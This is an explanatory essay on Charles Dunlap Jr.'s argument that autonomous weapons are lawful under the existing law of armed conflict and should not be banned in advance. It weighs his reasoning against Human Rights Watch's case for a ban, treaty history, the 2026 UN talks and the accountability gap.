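# Charles Dunlap Jr. on autonomous weapons and the law of war

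## Charles Dunlap and the law he applies to new weapons

Charles J. Dunlap Jr. is a retired United States Air Force major general and a military lawyer who teaches at Duke University's law school. He writes about the law of armed conflict, also called the law of war or international humanitarian law, which governs how war may be fought. Since at least 2015 he has argued that armed forces can lawfully use autonomous weapons under existing rules, and that states would be wrong to ban them in advance. These weapons are machines that can pick a target and fire on it without a person making that choice. Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition formed in 2013, want a treaty that bans them. Much of the disagreement depends on the older legal question of when a weapon is itself unlawful and when only a particular use of it is.

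### A military lawyer's career

Dunlap spent 34 years in the Air Force's Judge Advocate General's Corps. A judge advocate is an officer and lawyer who advises commanders on the law and may also prosecute, defend or judge cases in military courts. According to his Duke Law faculty biography, *Major General Charles J. Dunlap, Jr. USAF (Ret.)*, he was the senior lawyer at Air Combat Command and at US Strategic Command, served for two years as a trial judge for a circuit of 22 states, and deployed to the Middle East and Africa. His last post, from May 2006 to March 2010, was Deputy Judge Advocate General, where he helped supervise more than 2,200 judge advocates worldwide and several hundred civilian lawyers.

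Dunlap retired in June 2010 and joined Duke the next month, where he runs the Center on Law, Ethics and National Security. In 2015 he started a blog, Lawfire, and has since written more than 500 posts for it. Many people who have never read his work on weapons know him for "lawfare", his term for using or misusing law in place of military force to reach a military goal.

Dunlap's career gives him authority on what the rules require of a commander and how legal advice enters military decisions, because he did that work himself. Duke University's *About Maj. Gen. Charles J. Dunlap, Jr., USAF (Ret.)* records that he advised the Air Staff (the Air Force's headquarters) and commanders at all levels. He has no comparable authority on how well a machine's sensors and software will tell a farmer from a fighter, and much of the argument depends on that.

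Dunlap's background as a judge advocate also shapes his viewpoint. Judge advocates work for the force that will do the fighting, and their daily job is to find a lawful way to carry out an operation. They therefore tend to see a new weapon as an option that can be used under certain conditions. Dunlap is open about his sympathies. The Federalist Society's *Charles J. Dunlap Jr* page lists a 2014 talk of his titled "Drones: A Proponent's Perspective". In *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a 2015 guest post for Just Security, he complained of lawyers who "lack depth of understanding about the technologies they wish to regulate", or who know too little about how armies use them.

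The corps has no single position on this, though. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper for the Air Force's school for judge advocates, Cook agrees that autonomous weapons do not inherently violate current law. But Cook also considers them a fundamental departure from every earlier weapon, and wants a new legal requirement of "meaningful human control" added to the existing rules.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

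The most widely used definition of autonomous weapons comes from a November 2012 US Department of Defense directive. It covers any weapon system that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" from a person. People still set the system's limits beforehand.

The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects a warship from incoming missiles, shows how this works. It entered service in 1980, according to Chansoria (2015). The crew programs it in advance with the features of a threat, such as speed and altitude. When the radar picks up an object that fits, the gun can open fire by itself, because a missile may leave no time for anyone to approve the shot.

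A crew on the ground flies a remotely piloted drone such as the Predator, decides what to attack and fires its missile. In *War torts*, Crootof distinguishes these drones from autonomous weapons, which can independently select and engage a target. Some weapons fall between the two, such as "fire and forget" missiles. The pilot identifies the target, and the missile then locks on and steers itself there. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous because a human chose the target.

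The Pentagon's definition is broad enough to include machines that a person watches and can override, such as the Patriot missile defence system. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which set off much of the legal debate, focused more narrowly on robots that could select and engage targets with no human intervention. Some experts then expected such robots within 20 to 30 years. The report left aside automatic defences like Phalanx, which Chansoria observes are generally accepted as legitimate. Navies have used these defences for decades and hardly anyone accuses them of breaking the law, which suggests that firing without a human's approval of each shot is not enough to make a weapon illegal. Critics object mainly to machines that would search for people in places where civilians live.

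The definition of autonomous weapons is still in dispute. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross defines them as weapons that search for, identify and attack targets without "meaningful" human intervention, which leaves open how much intervention is meaningful. Wood, in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), argues that critics define the weapons too broadly and misunderstand the rule they say the weapons break.

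### The four principles

Dunlap tests any weapon, old or new, against what he calls the four core principles of the law of armed conflict. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American military lawyers, write in *Out of the loop* that this law balances a state's interest in winning against the interest in limiting harm, and that it has never tried to secure a fair fight.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. A gunner may shell an artillery battery in an orchard, but may not shell the farmhouse next to it just because the family inside supports the enemy. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. If an attacker is in real doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the law requires treating that person as one.

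Military necessity allows the measures that an army needs to defeat its enemy, unless another rule forbids them. Engineers may blow up a bridge that an enemy column is about to cross, but they may not burn down the town behind it after the column has surrendered.

The principle of avoiding unnecessary suffering protects soldiers by forbidding weapons that worsen their wounds for no military purpose, such as a bomb filled with fragments designed to be hard for surgeons to find. Whether a weapon is autonomous hardly matters under this rule, which concerns what the weapon does to a body rather than who or what aimed it.

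Proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. A commander may not flatten an occupied apartment block to destroy one tank parked beside it. The test depends on what the attacker reasonably expected when deciding to attack. If an attacker reasonably expected five civilian deaths and fifteen civilians died, the attack was still lawful as long as five deaths would not have been excessive.

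### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

*Losing Humanity* concluded that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with these rules and called on governments to ban them. Within months, Schmitt (2013) published the best-known legal reply, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, which accused the report of conflating two separate parts of the law. Schmitt headed the international law department at the US Naval War College at the time. Dunlap later wrote that Schmitt had "politely eviscerate[d]" the report, and credited Schmitt's practical experience as a military lawyer.

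Schmitt uses a rifle as his example of a lawful weapon that can be used unlawfully. A soldier who shoots a civilian with it commits a crime, but the rifle is still a lawful weapon. Biological weapons are unlawful in themselves because the law forbids every use of them, even against enemy troops.

A weapon can fall into that forbidden class if it causes unnecessary suffering by design, if it cannot be aimed at a specific military objective, or if it hits its target but then has effects that nobody can control, as when an infection spreads from soldiers to everyone else.

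The second of these, the weapon that nobody can aim, matters most for autonomous weapons, and Schmitt thinks people often misread it. His example is the SCUD, the inaccurate missile that Iraq launched during the Gulf War of 1990–91. Iraq broke the law when it fired SCUDs towards cities, even cities with military objectives in them, because the missile could not reliably hit those objectives. The SCUD was not unlawful in itself, because Iraq could lawfully have fired it at troops in open desert.

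He applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons, arguing that even one completely unable to tell a civilian from a soldier can be lawful, because some battlefields have no civilians on them. A commander could send it against a tank formation in remote desert, or launch it from a warship on the high seas, far from any shipping route. Releasing it on a road that carries both military and civilian traffic would be unlawful, but that would not make the weapon itself unlawful.

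The legal limit depends on where the designers intend the weapon to be used. An anti-personnel machine built for cities is unlawful in itself if it cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. A machine built for empty ground that cannot distinguish them must have some means of staying there, such as a short range or a boundary that operators program in.

Schmitt and Human Rights Watch therefore disagree largely about whether autonomous weapons are unlawful in themselves or only in certain uses. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, sets out the order in which the legal tests apply. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review a new weapon to make sure that it is not indiscriminate by nature or likely to cause unnecessary injury. The rules of distinction and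 proportionality then govern each use of it. If autonomous weapons are unlawful in themselves, they fail the review, and no amount of care by a commander can make their use lawful. If they pass, each attack has to be judged separately, and a treaty banning the whole class would also forbid attacks that break no rule.

Schmitt answers the other side by arguing that if no autonomous weapon could ever meet the legal standards, customary law, which binds all states, would already forbid them all, even without a new treaty. The logic is fair, but a treaty could still be useful, because states disagree about what custom forbids and a written ban can settle the disagreement.

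Schmitt seems to have the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether autonomous weapons are unlawful in themselves. A weapon needs only one realistic lawful use to avoid that category, and these could be used lawfully in the desert or on the high seas. But the test is very easy to pass, and passing it shows almost nothing about whether anyone may use the weapon in a town, which is the use that worries Human Rights Watch. The main question is therefore whether the rules on use can be effective when a machine picks the targets.

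Schmitt answers that people do the legal reasoning beforehand. Sensors might detect that a figure is the size of a child, which makes it less likely to be a combatant, or that it has just launched a missile, which makes it more likely. Humans would decide how much doubt about a target should stop the machine from firing. If they let it attack despite unreasonable doubt, the attack would be indiscriminate.

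Proportionality works in a similar way. Armed forces already have a procedure for estimating civilian casualties from factors such as blast effect and the construction of nearby buildings, and Schmitt sees no reason why a machine could not do a similar calculation. Military advantage is harder to assess because it changes with the battle. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops is worth more than destroying one far from the front. He proposes that operators fix in advance the most civilian harm the machine may cause to destroy, say, a tank. They would set the figure very conservatively and adjust it as the campaign went on. The machine could then raise it within limits, for instance if it found a concentration of tanks instead of a single one.

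Dunlap says the Human Rights Watch report overlooked attackers' duty to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, which includes checking the target and choosing the means of attack that will do the least harm. If it is feasible to send a surveillance aircraft to confirm where the enemy is, a commander may not launch the autonomous weapon without doing so first.

Schmitt concedes that an algorithm able to measure doubt precisely would be "highly challenging" to build, and that machines were unlikely in the near future to make robust assessments of military advantage. He was also writing in 2013 about fully autonomous weapons, which he said had not left the drawing board. A ceiling set before launch is only as reliable as the operators' guess about what the machine will encounter. Schmitt replies that soldiers encounter surprises too, and that the law requires them to be reasonable,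 not perfect. He is right about soldiers, but with a machine the reasonable judgement has to come from the people who launched it, possibly hours earlier and with less information than someone on the spot would have.

Other lawyers reject the classification itself. Mary Ellen O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, holds that features of the technology make fully autonomous weapons "inherently unlawful", and that nobody may reinterpret the legal standards to permit them. The question was still unsettled in July 2026, when JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* quoted Tim McFarland of the University of Queensland, who finds no rule that necessarily excludes "a degree of reliance on machines", which is much less than leaving the whole decision to the machine.

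Dunlap sides with Schmitt. Dunlap (2016), in *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons*, concludes that autonomous weapons are not unlawful, that the law of armed conflict applies to them as it does to any other weapon, and that states would do better to develop norms for controlling them than to ban them outright. His 2015 post had already stated the general rule that if a technology is "used in compliance with those principles, it ought to be lawful".

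## His case against banning weapons by type

Dunlap reached that rule by looking at weapons that states had already banned. In a 2015 post for Just Security, he complains that a treaty banning a specific weapon reflects the science and fears of the time when diplomats wrote it. Engineers keep improving the weapon but the ban stays the same, so an army may have to use a deadlier legal weapon instead of a milder banned one. Armies that ignore the law use banned weapons anyway. Dunlap concludes that states should judge weapons by their effects, insist on strict compliance with the four core principles, and stop trying to "demonize specific technologies".

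### Blinding lasers

In 1995, states added Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. The protocol bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but not lasers that blind by accident or lasers that kill. The US Navy announced in late 2014 that a laser gun aboard the USS Ponce was ready for combat. In *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?*, published by Just Security, Dunlap pointed out that the law would let a crew burn enemy sailors to death with such a weapon, provided it caused no unnecessary suffering, but would forbid using a laser built only to blind them permanently.

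The International Committee of the Red Cross defended the ban on blinding lasers by arguing that blindness leaves a person "virtually unable to work or to function independently" and that no prosthesis can replace sight. Dunlap thinks the first claim insults blind people, millions of whom live full lives, and that medical advances are making the second increasingly wrong.

Dunlap is right about the wording. But comparing blindness with death is fair only if soldiers would otherwise have killed the people they blinded. The Red Cross was comparing blindness with ordinary wounds, and said that 60 per cent of war casualties survive and fully recover. An army with a cheap blinding laser might use it in addition to its rifles, against people it would otherwise have missed or lightly wounded. In that case, the ban prevents blindness without causing more deaths. Nobody knows whether armies would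 have used the laser in place of rifle fire or in addition to it, because the ban came before the weapon was in general use.

### Tear gas, trenches and runways

Soldiers may not use tear gas in combat, although police may use it on crowds. Dunlap compares this ban with an episode from the 1991 Gulf War, when American tanks fitted with ploughs buried alive Iraqi infantry who had stayed in their trenches to fight. The law of armed conflict allowed this. Dunlap asks whether being buried alive is really less horrific than being temporarily incapacitated by a chemical.

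The Chemical Weapons Convention, which expressly bans riot-control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare, was concluded in 1993, so it cannot be why the Americans used ploughs two years earlier. States also banned these agents deliberately. Dunlap (2001) made this point in *Law and Military Interventions*, a paper he wrote for a Harvard conference while still a colonel, when he said that the weapons expert John Alexander "overstates his case somewhat". Yet in 2015 he quoted with approval an essay in which Alexander blamed such treaties on people who never imagined that chemicals could reduce casualties.

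Just Security's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Policy-Making Amid Disruptive Technological Change*, a 2017 post that answers Dunlap by name, also gives a reason to ban even mild gas. It compares gas with bombing in the Second World War. European armies kept gas off the battlefield entirely throughout the war. They tried to limit bombing to military targets, but German crews bombed central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin, and Hitler launched the Blitz. A soldier who sees a cloud of gas cannot easily tell tear gas from something worse, so a rule that permits some gas risks the same kind of escalation.

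Dunlap uses landmines to argue that banning a type of weapon can lead armies to use more destructive ones. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines. He thinks its drafters had in mind "dumb" mines, which stay live in the ground long after a war, but the treaty also covers "smart" mines that disarm themselves after a set period. An aircraft can drop a CBU-89, which scatters self-neutralizing anti-tank and anti-personnel mines over an airfield and closes it temporarily. An army bound by the treaty may have to break up the runway with high explosives instead, and then relief flights cannot land when the war ends. Similarly, if soldiers cannot scatter mines around the entrance to a cave where fighters are hiding, they may blow up the entrance and entomb everyone inside, or use a thermobaric bomb, which sets fire to the air and sucks out the oxygen.

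These drawbacks are real, though perhaps smaller than he suggests. The treaty covers only anti-personnel mines, so an army could still scatter anti-tank mines on the runway, though enemy engineers would find those easier to clear. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) also notes that the self-destruct mechanisms in smart mines can fail, so the danger to civilians never disappears completely.

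History partly supports Dunlap's general claim that bans go out of date. According to the 2017 post, the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned explosive bullets under 400 grams, a limit that modern tracer and grenade rounds technically break. Rules from before the First World War prohibited gas only when projectiles delivered it, so Germany released it from canisters at Ypres in 1915. The treaties that outlawed germ warfare in 1972 and environmental warfare in 1976 have lasted better, as has the 1995 laser protocol. The post suggests that this may be because their drafters described an intended use or harm instead of a technical specification. If so, the laser protocol, one of Dunlap's main targets, is already close to what he recommends, because its drafters defined the weapon by the injury it is built to cause.

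In December 2015, Dunlap made the argument on the Red Cross's Intercross blog, in reply to its deputy legal adviser, Kelly Geoghegan. In his post, *A Better Way to Protect Civilians and Combatants than Weapons Bans*, he professed "great respect and admiration" for the Red Cross but proposed strict adherence to the core principles of the law of war instead of bans.

Dunlap referred back to that reply in 2021, when the Red Cross called for new rules on autonomous weapons. He was introducing a guest post on his blog, *In Backing Future Autonomous Weapons Ban, the ICRC Appears Intent on Repeating Past Mistakes* (2021), by Cox, a former army lawyer. In his introduction, he offered a test under which special rules are unnecessary if operations with autonomous weapons obey the principles at least as well as a commander could reasonably expect of weapons without autonomy. He also worried that soldiers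 may lose respect for the law as a whole if they see it forbid a weapon that plainly protects civilians better.

### Lawfare and the unscrupulous enemy

Dunlap's distrust of bans is connected to his best-known idea, lawfare, which he defined in the 2001 paper as a method of warfare in which "law is used as a means of realizing a military objective". He traced the word to an Australian essay of 1975. He was thinking mostly of enemies who could not defeat the United States in battle and tried instead to make its conduct look criminal, so that the public would stop supporting the war.

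His model was the 1991 bombing of the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad. Coalition planners took it for a command post, but families of Iraqi officials were sheltering there. Dunlap holds that the attack broke no law. Even so, after pictures of the bodies appeared, coalition leaders put the city virtually off limits to their aircraft. He argued that later enemies learned to arrange such scenes, and cited press reports that the Taliban had parked a tank and two anti-aircraft guns under trees in front of an office of the aid organisation CARE.

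Lawfare need not be an abuse, however. In the US Army journal *Military Review*, Dunlap (2017) gives the example of a contract to buy up valuable satellite imagery to keep it out of hostile hands, and he calls the contract a legal "weapon".

Dunlap argues that banning a weapon can give adversaries an opening to abuse the law. His example is the cluster bomb, which scatters many small bomblets and can destroy an anti-aircraft battery on top of a dam without breaching the dam. He wrote in 2001 that a treaty forbidding cluster bombs "invites adversaries to wage lawfare" by putting their guns in such places. In 2015 he demanded more generally that lawyers "red team" the law of armed conflict, a military term for attacking your own plan as an enemy would, to work out how an unscrupulous army could exploit a rule.

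Dunlap does not call the campaign against autonomous weapons lawfare in either the 2015 post or his 2021 introduction. He criticizes the quality of Human Rights Watch's effort, calling it "uncharacteristically ill-reasoned". In his account of cluster bombs, the enemies who take advantage of a ban are waging lawfare, while the people who campaigned for the ban are at worst naive. Cox comes closer to the accusation when he finds the tactics of humanitarian groups strikingly similar to lawfare, but he accepts that the word does not really fit people who are not fighting a war and proposes "lawscaping" instead.

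### The campaign's answer

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called for urgent action to "preemptively ban lethal robot weapons" in its launch statement, which Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes. By 2017 the campaign had more than 60 member organisations. The fullest defence of its position is *Making the Case* (2016), which Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. It answers 16 objections, several of which Dunlap also raises.

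One argument against a ban is that armies could confine autonomous weapons to places where they are lawful, such as empty desert. Human Rights Watch replies that defenders of cluster bombs made the same argument, and that armies then used the bombs in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Once a weapon is in the arsenal, a commander in trouble will be tempted to use it. A complete ban is also easier to enforce, because any use is a violation and nobody has to investigate whether a particular attack met the conditions.

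Another argument against a ban is that existing law is enough. Human Rights Watch points out that this law mostly governs the use of weapons, whereas a treaty could also stop states from developing and producing them. It also puts little trust in Article 36 reviews. In 2016 it knew of fewer than 30 states with a procedure for carrying them out. States do not have to publish the results, and Human Rights Watch knew of no state that had stopped developing a weapon because it failed a review.

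Dunlap wants lawyers to red-team bans, but red-teaming his own 2021 test in the same way exposes a serious difficulty. An unscrupulous government could send autonomous weapons into a town, claim that its commanders had reasonably expected them to do as well as ordinary weapons, and keep the weapons' test results secret. Outsiders would struggle to disprove the claim. They could more easily identify a breach of a complete ban, although they would still have to prove that no human had chosen the target.

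Human Rights Watch answers the objection that a ban is premature with the precautionary principle from environmental law, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when serious or irreversible harm threatens. The principle works best when precaution has few drawbacks. Human Rights Watch considers the cost of negotiating and implementing a treaty, which is small, but Dunlap would count the people who die because an army had to use a cruder weapon, and nobody yet knows how many that would be.

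Dunlap and supporters of weapons bans disagree most about the role of emotion. He thinks it has driven most of these bans, and cites a historian who traced the taboo on chemical weapons to an innate human aversion to poison. He suggests that hostility to drones goes back to our ancestors' fear of predators, and that it makes military sense for the Air Force to play on that fear with names like Predator and Reaper. He expected emotion to drive the UN's discussion of autonomous weapons too.

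Human Rights Watch does not deny that feeling matters. It relies on the Martens Clause, a provision in Additional Protocol I and older treaties. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause still protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch acknowledges that lawyers disagree about whether the clause is a separate legal standard or only a guide to interpreting other rules. *Making the Case* describes how shared horror at blinding weapons helped bring about the 1995 laser protocol, even though not all states agreed that the lasers broke the core principles. Dunlap would accept much of that history but regards it as an example of bad lawmaking, while Human Rights Watch sees it as the precedent to follow.

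His evolutionary explanation supports his case less than he wants it to. People may dislike being hunted by machines because lions hunted their ancestors, and still be right to dislike it. But Human Rights Watch's evidence of a public conscience is thin. It cites a 2015 survey of 1,002 people from 54 countries, 56 per cent of whom opposed the weapons, and a 2013 US poll in which a larger majority opposed them.

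### Did the landmine ban work?

Dunlap claims that neither the Ottawa Convention nor any other treaty has "even slightly diminished the use of mine-like weapons". He cites as evidence the improvised bombs that had killed more than 2,500 Americans.

Those deaths show that insurgents do not obey treaties, but they are weak evidence about whether the treaty led governments to lay fewer mines, as it was meant to. Stimson Center's *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention* credits the treaty with a measurable reduction in civilian deaths and injuries, and with demining that returned thousands of acres to productive use. Clearance can reduce casualties even if armies lay as many mines as before, so this does not directly refute Dunlap. But in his 2015 post, he complains that recent US policy on mines would put American troops in "much the same quandary" as the treaty's members, although the United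 States never joined. If so, this is evidence against him, because a non-member had restricted its own use of mines, which is the kind of influence that Human Rights Watch expects the stigma of a ban to have.

That influence has limits. Russia never joined either, and human rights organisations report that it has used anti-personnel mines widely in Ukraine since 2022, according to Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention*. In November 2024 the Biden administration agreed to supply mines to Ukraine. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal from the mine ban treaty in December 2025, with Finland and Poland to follow in early 2026. All five cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. No humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions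 treaty in March 2025 (Lieber Institute, *Assessing the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Mine Convention Withdrawals*).

The withdrawals are the best evidence for Dunlap's view that bans disarm the law-abiding, since these governments decided they could not do without a weapon that their most likely enemy was using. But Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty. Garbino and Anctil Avoine, in *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?*, count 166 members as of August 2025, so the great majority remain bound and "not even slightly" is too strong.

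### From mines to machines that choose targets

In each of Dunlap's examples, a commander has two weapons and knows roughly what each will do, but the law forbids the less harmful one. The effects of tear gas wear off, and a smart mine deactivates itself after a set time. With an autonomous weapon, the commander may not know which option is less harmful, because that depends on how well the weapon selects targets in a particular place. The examples show that banning a type of weapon could increase harm, but they are not evidence that banning autonomous weapons would.

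The objection to autonomous weapons also differs from the objection to gas and blinding lasers, which concerns what those weapons do to the body. An autonomous gun may fire the same bullet as a soldier's rifle, but critics object that no person decided to fire it at that target. Dunlap anticipated this objection in 2001, when he wrote that lawyers should judge robotic weapons by whether their effects respect the law, not by how they achieve those effects. That answers the critics only if how a weapon kills does not matter in itself, which is the point in dispute. The same difference weakens the campaign's favourite precedent, the ban on blinding lasers. States could outlaw those lasers by naming an injury and keep every other military use of lasers, but autonomy causes no distinctive injury that states could name in a ban.

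Mines resemble autonomous weapons in one way that is awkward for Dunlap's argument, since a mine also strikes without anyone deciding to hit that particular victim. TRENDS's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* stresses that a mine cannot tell a civilian from a combatant. A "smart" mine is dangerous for a limited time, but while it is live it cannot make that distinction either. An autonomous weapon could at least try, so its defenders can fairly argue that it might do better than a mine, but they have to show that it does.

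Of Dunlap's arguments, his worry about outdated rules applies best to autonomous weapons, since software changes faster than mines did. A good answer in the 2017 post is to write the rule about people instead of machines. States would decide which choices in war need human judgement, and those decisions need not change when the technology does. The campaigners have moved in this direction. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, which is critical of them, describes their demands shifting from a total ban, to a ban on offensive systems, to a requirement of meaningful human control.

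Dunlap might have less reason to object to a narrower rule of this kind than his slogans suggest. In his 2015 post, he praises Protocol II of the conventional weapons treaty, which forbids indiscriminate use of mines and requires armies to mark minefields and clear them afterwards. He evidently accepts rules for one type of weapon when they regulate it without banning it.

### The UN talks in late 2026

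States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the same convention, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two plans for turning the discussions into negotiations. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair one of the main committees, proposed 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028, ending in a draft protocol. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of talks and a draft within 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

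The parties met in Geneva from 16 November. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 governments in favour of a binding agreement. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the attempt to agree a mandate for a treaty collapsed over Russian objections early on 21 November, after an all-night session. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. The group of experts will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

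Cox argued in 2021 that the lack of consensus in this forum meant that "a ban is currently not warranted". That doesn't follow, as the November meeting shows, because a single party can block consensus whatever the other 127 think. The meeting also gives some reason to doubt that treaties burden only law-abiding states. If Russia expected to ignore a treaty without consequences, it had little reason to hold out all night against one, although it may just have wanted to avoid the stigma.

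Cox argues more persuasively that Russia would not be bound by a treaty negotiated elsewhere. When talks on landmines stalled under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, campaigners left that forum and got the Ottawa Convention, which binds only the countries that joined. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, and they would no longer need Russia's consent.

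## Who is accountable when an autonomous weapon breaks the law

Campaigners want a treaty partly because they doubt that any court could punish someone after an autonomous weapon killed civilians unlawfully. Lawyers call this the accountability gap, meaning that the law could hold no person responsible for some unlawful killings by these weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), another report with the Harvard clinic, is the fullest account of this worry, and it came out when fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that tracks drones and automatically aims a gun at them, and JURIST argued that the law on responsibility had not caught up with weapons already in the field.

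### Why nobody might be guilty

A crime normally requires both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine could fire on a surrendering soldier but could not commit a war crime, because it has no intentions. International courts generally try only human beings, and changing that rule would achieve little, because a machine cannot suffer from punishment or learn from it.

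Prosecutors would then look to the person who launched the weapon. Human Rights Watch accepts that an officer who launches it intending to kill civilians is guilty. But if the weapon attacks civilians and the officer neither ordered nor foresaw it, there is no criminal intent to prove. The same is usually true of the programmers. Even if someone did intend a crime, the operator and the programmers could blame each other.

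That leaves command responsibility, under which a commander is criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about. Human Rights Watch treats the weapon as the subordinate and finds that the doctrine fails at every step. The subordinate must have committed a crime, which a machine cannot do. The commander must have known of the danger or had information alarming enough to call for an inquiry. Neglecting to look for such information does not make the commander liable.

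It is hard to say what would count as a warning to a commander. If a machine mistook a civilian for a fighter last month, that might put its commander on notice about that machine alone, or about every machine running the same software. It might or might not also warn of other kinds of error, such as misjudging proportionality. Finally, the commander must have been able to prevent the crime or punish it. Punishing a machine is pointless, and preventing the attack may be impossible if the weapon fires faster than a person can react or the radio link has failed.

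Victims could try suing for damages instead. Human Rights Watch examines such suits in the United States, where courts are relatively open to them, and finds that immunity mostly prevents them. The military is immune from suits over policy decisions, which probably include its choice of weapons, and from suits over wartime combat and acts in foreign countries. A manufacturer is immune if it followed the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead the military. It has a separate immunity for acts of war.

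Even without these immunities, victims would have to prove that the weapon was defective. Civilian deaths alone would not prove a defect, because a lawful attack can also kill civilians. A no-fault scheme could compensate the families, but Human Rights Watch objects that it would neither condemn anyone nor deter future killings.

Much of this argument depends on comparing the machine to a soldier. Human Rights Watch says the machine is too unlike a person to commit a crime, yet enough like a soldier that its commander did not personally carry out the attack. It is simpler to call the machine a weapon and its launch an attack. The person launching it then has the usual duties to verify targets and take precautions. Human Rights Watch considers this reading and says it makes no difference, because the operator would probably not have foreseen the deaths. That is right if nobody could have foreseen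 them, but an operator who had no good reason to trust the weapon in that place was already at fault when launching it.

### Dunlap's reply

Dunlap answered a year later in *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons: Much Ado About Nothing?*. He focuses on the word "guarantees" in Human Rights Watch's claim that neither criminal nor civil law "guarantees adequate accountability" for the people involved in using these weapons. He replies that no one can "guarantee" accountability, but that "there are sufficient legal tools to do so when appropriate", since the law covers these weapons like any others.

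Dunlap is right that the law doesn't guarantee criminal punishment even when humans aim the weapons. In October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. US Central Command found that the crew had not known it was a hospital. The military disciplined 16 service members and prosecuted none of them. Requiring a guarantee of criminal punishment would therefore rule out ordinary gunships as well as autonomous weapons.

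However, Human Rights Watch argues that commanders would escape liability in most cases, which is a stronger claim than that liability isn't guaranteed. To answer it, Dunlap has to show that the tools would work reasonably often, and their existence alone does not show that.

American military law has tools for holding officers accountable that *Mind the Gap* mostly leaves out, because its chapter on criminal liability deals with international criminal law. An American officer is far more likely to face a court martial than an international tribunal. The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces, makes it an offence to neglect a duty, and the prosecutor does not have to prove intent to harm. Superiors can also reprimand officers or remove them from command without a trial. The weakness is that the armed forces decide for themselves whether to use these tools.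 A conviction for neglect also carries much less condemnation than one for a war crime.

### The Pentagon's own rules

For autonomous weapons, the most specific American duties that an officer could neglect come from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the 2012 policy that gave these weapons their usual definition. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023. The directive covers autonomous weapons from design and testing through to use in combat, as well as semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

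US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), this does not mean that a person must approve each shot. An officer who assesses an area, decides that the weapon suits it and launches the weapon has exercised judgement, even if the machine then finds its own targets. The officer must also act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

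The directive requires realistic testing of the hardware and software, and new tests after significant changes. Lawyers must review the weapon before the military fields it. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before fielding. Systems that defend bases and ships under human supervision, such as Phalanx, are exempt from this senior review. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

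The directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks notes, though people often mistake these hurdles for a prohibition. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, described the 2012 version as a temporary ban on lethal, fully autonomous weapons. The 2023 revision added a flowchart for officials and a working group to guide projects through the process, but no major new limits, as Breaking Defense reported. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and accountability problems.

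The directive helps with accountability in one way, because test results and signed approvals are evidence of what people knew. If a test exposed a fault, a commander who received the results can hardly claim to have had no warning, which helps settle what counts as an alarm. But the directive is an internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite, and it gives victims no right to sue.

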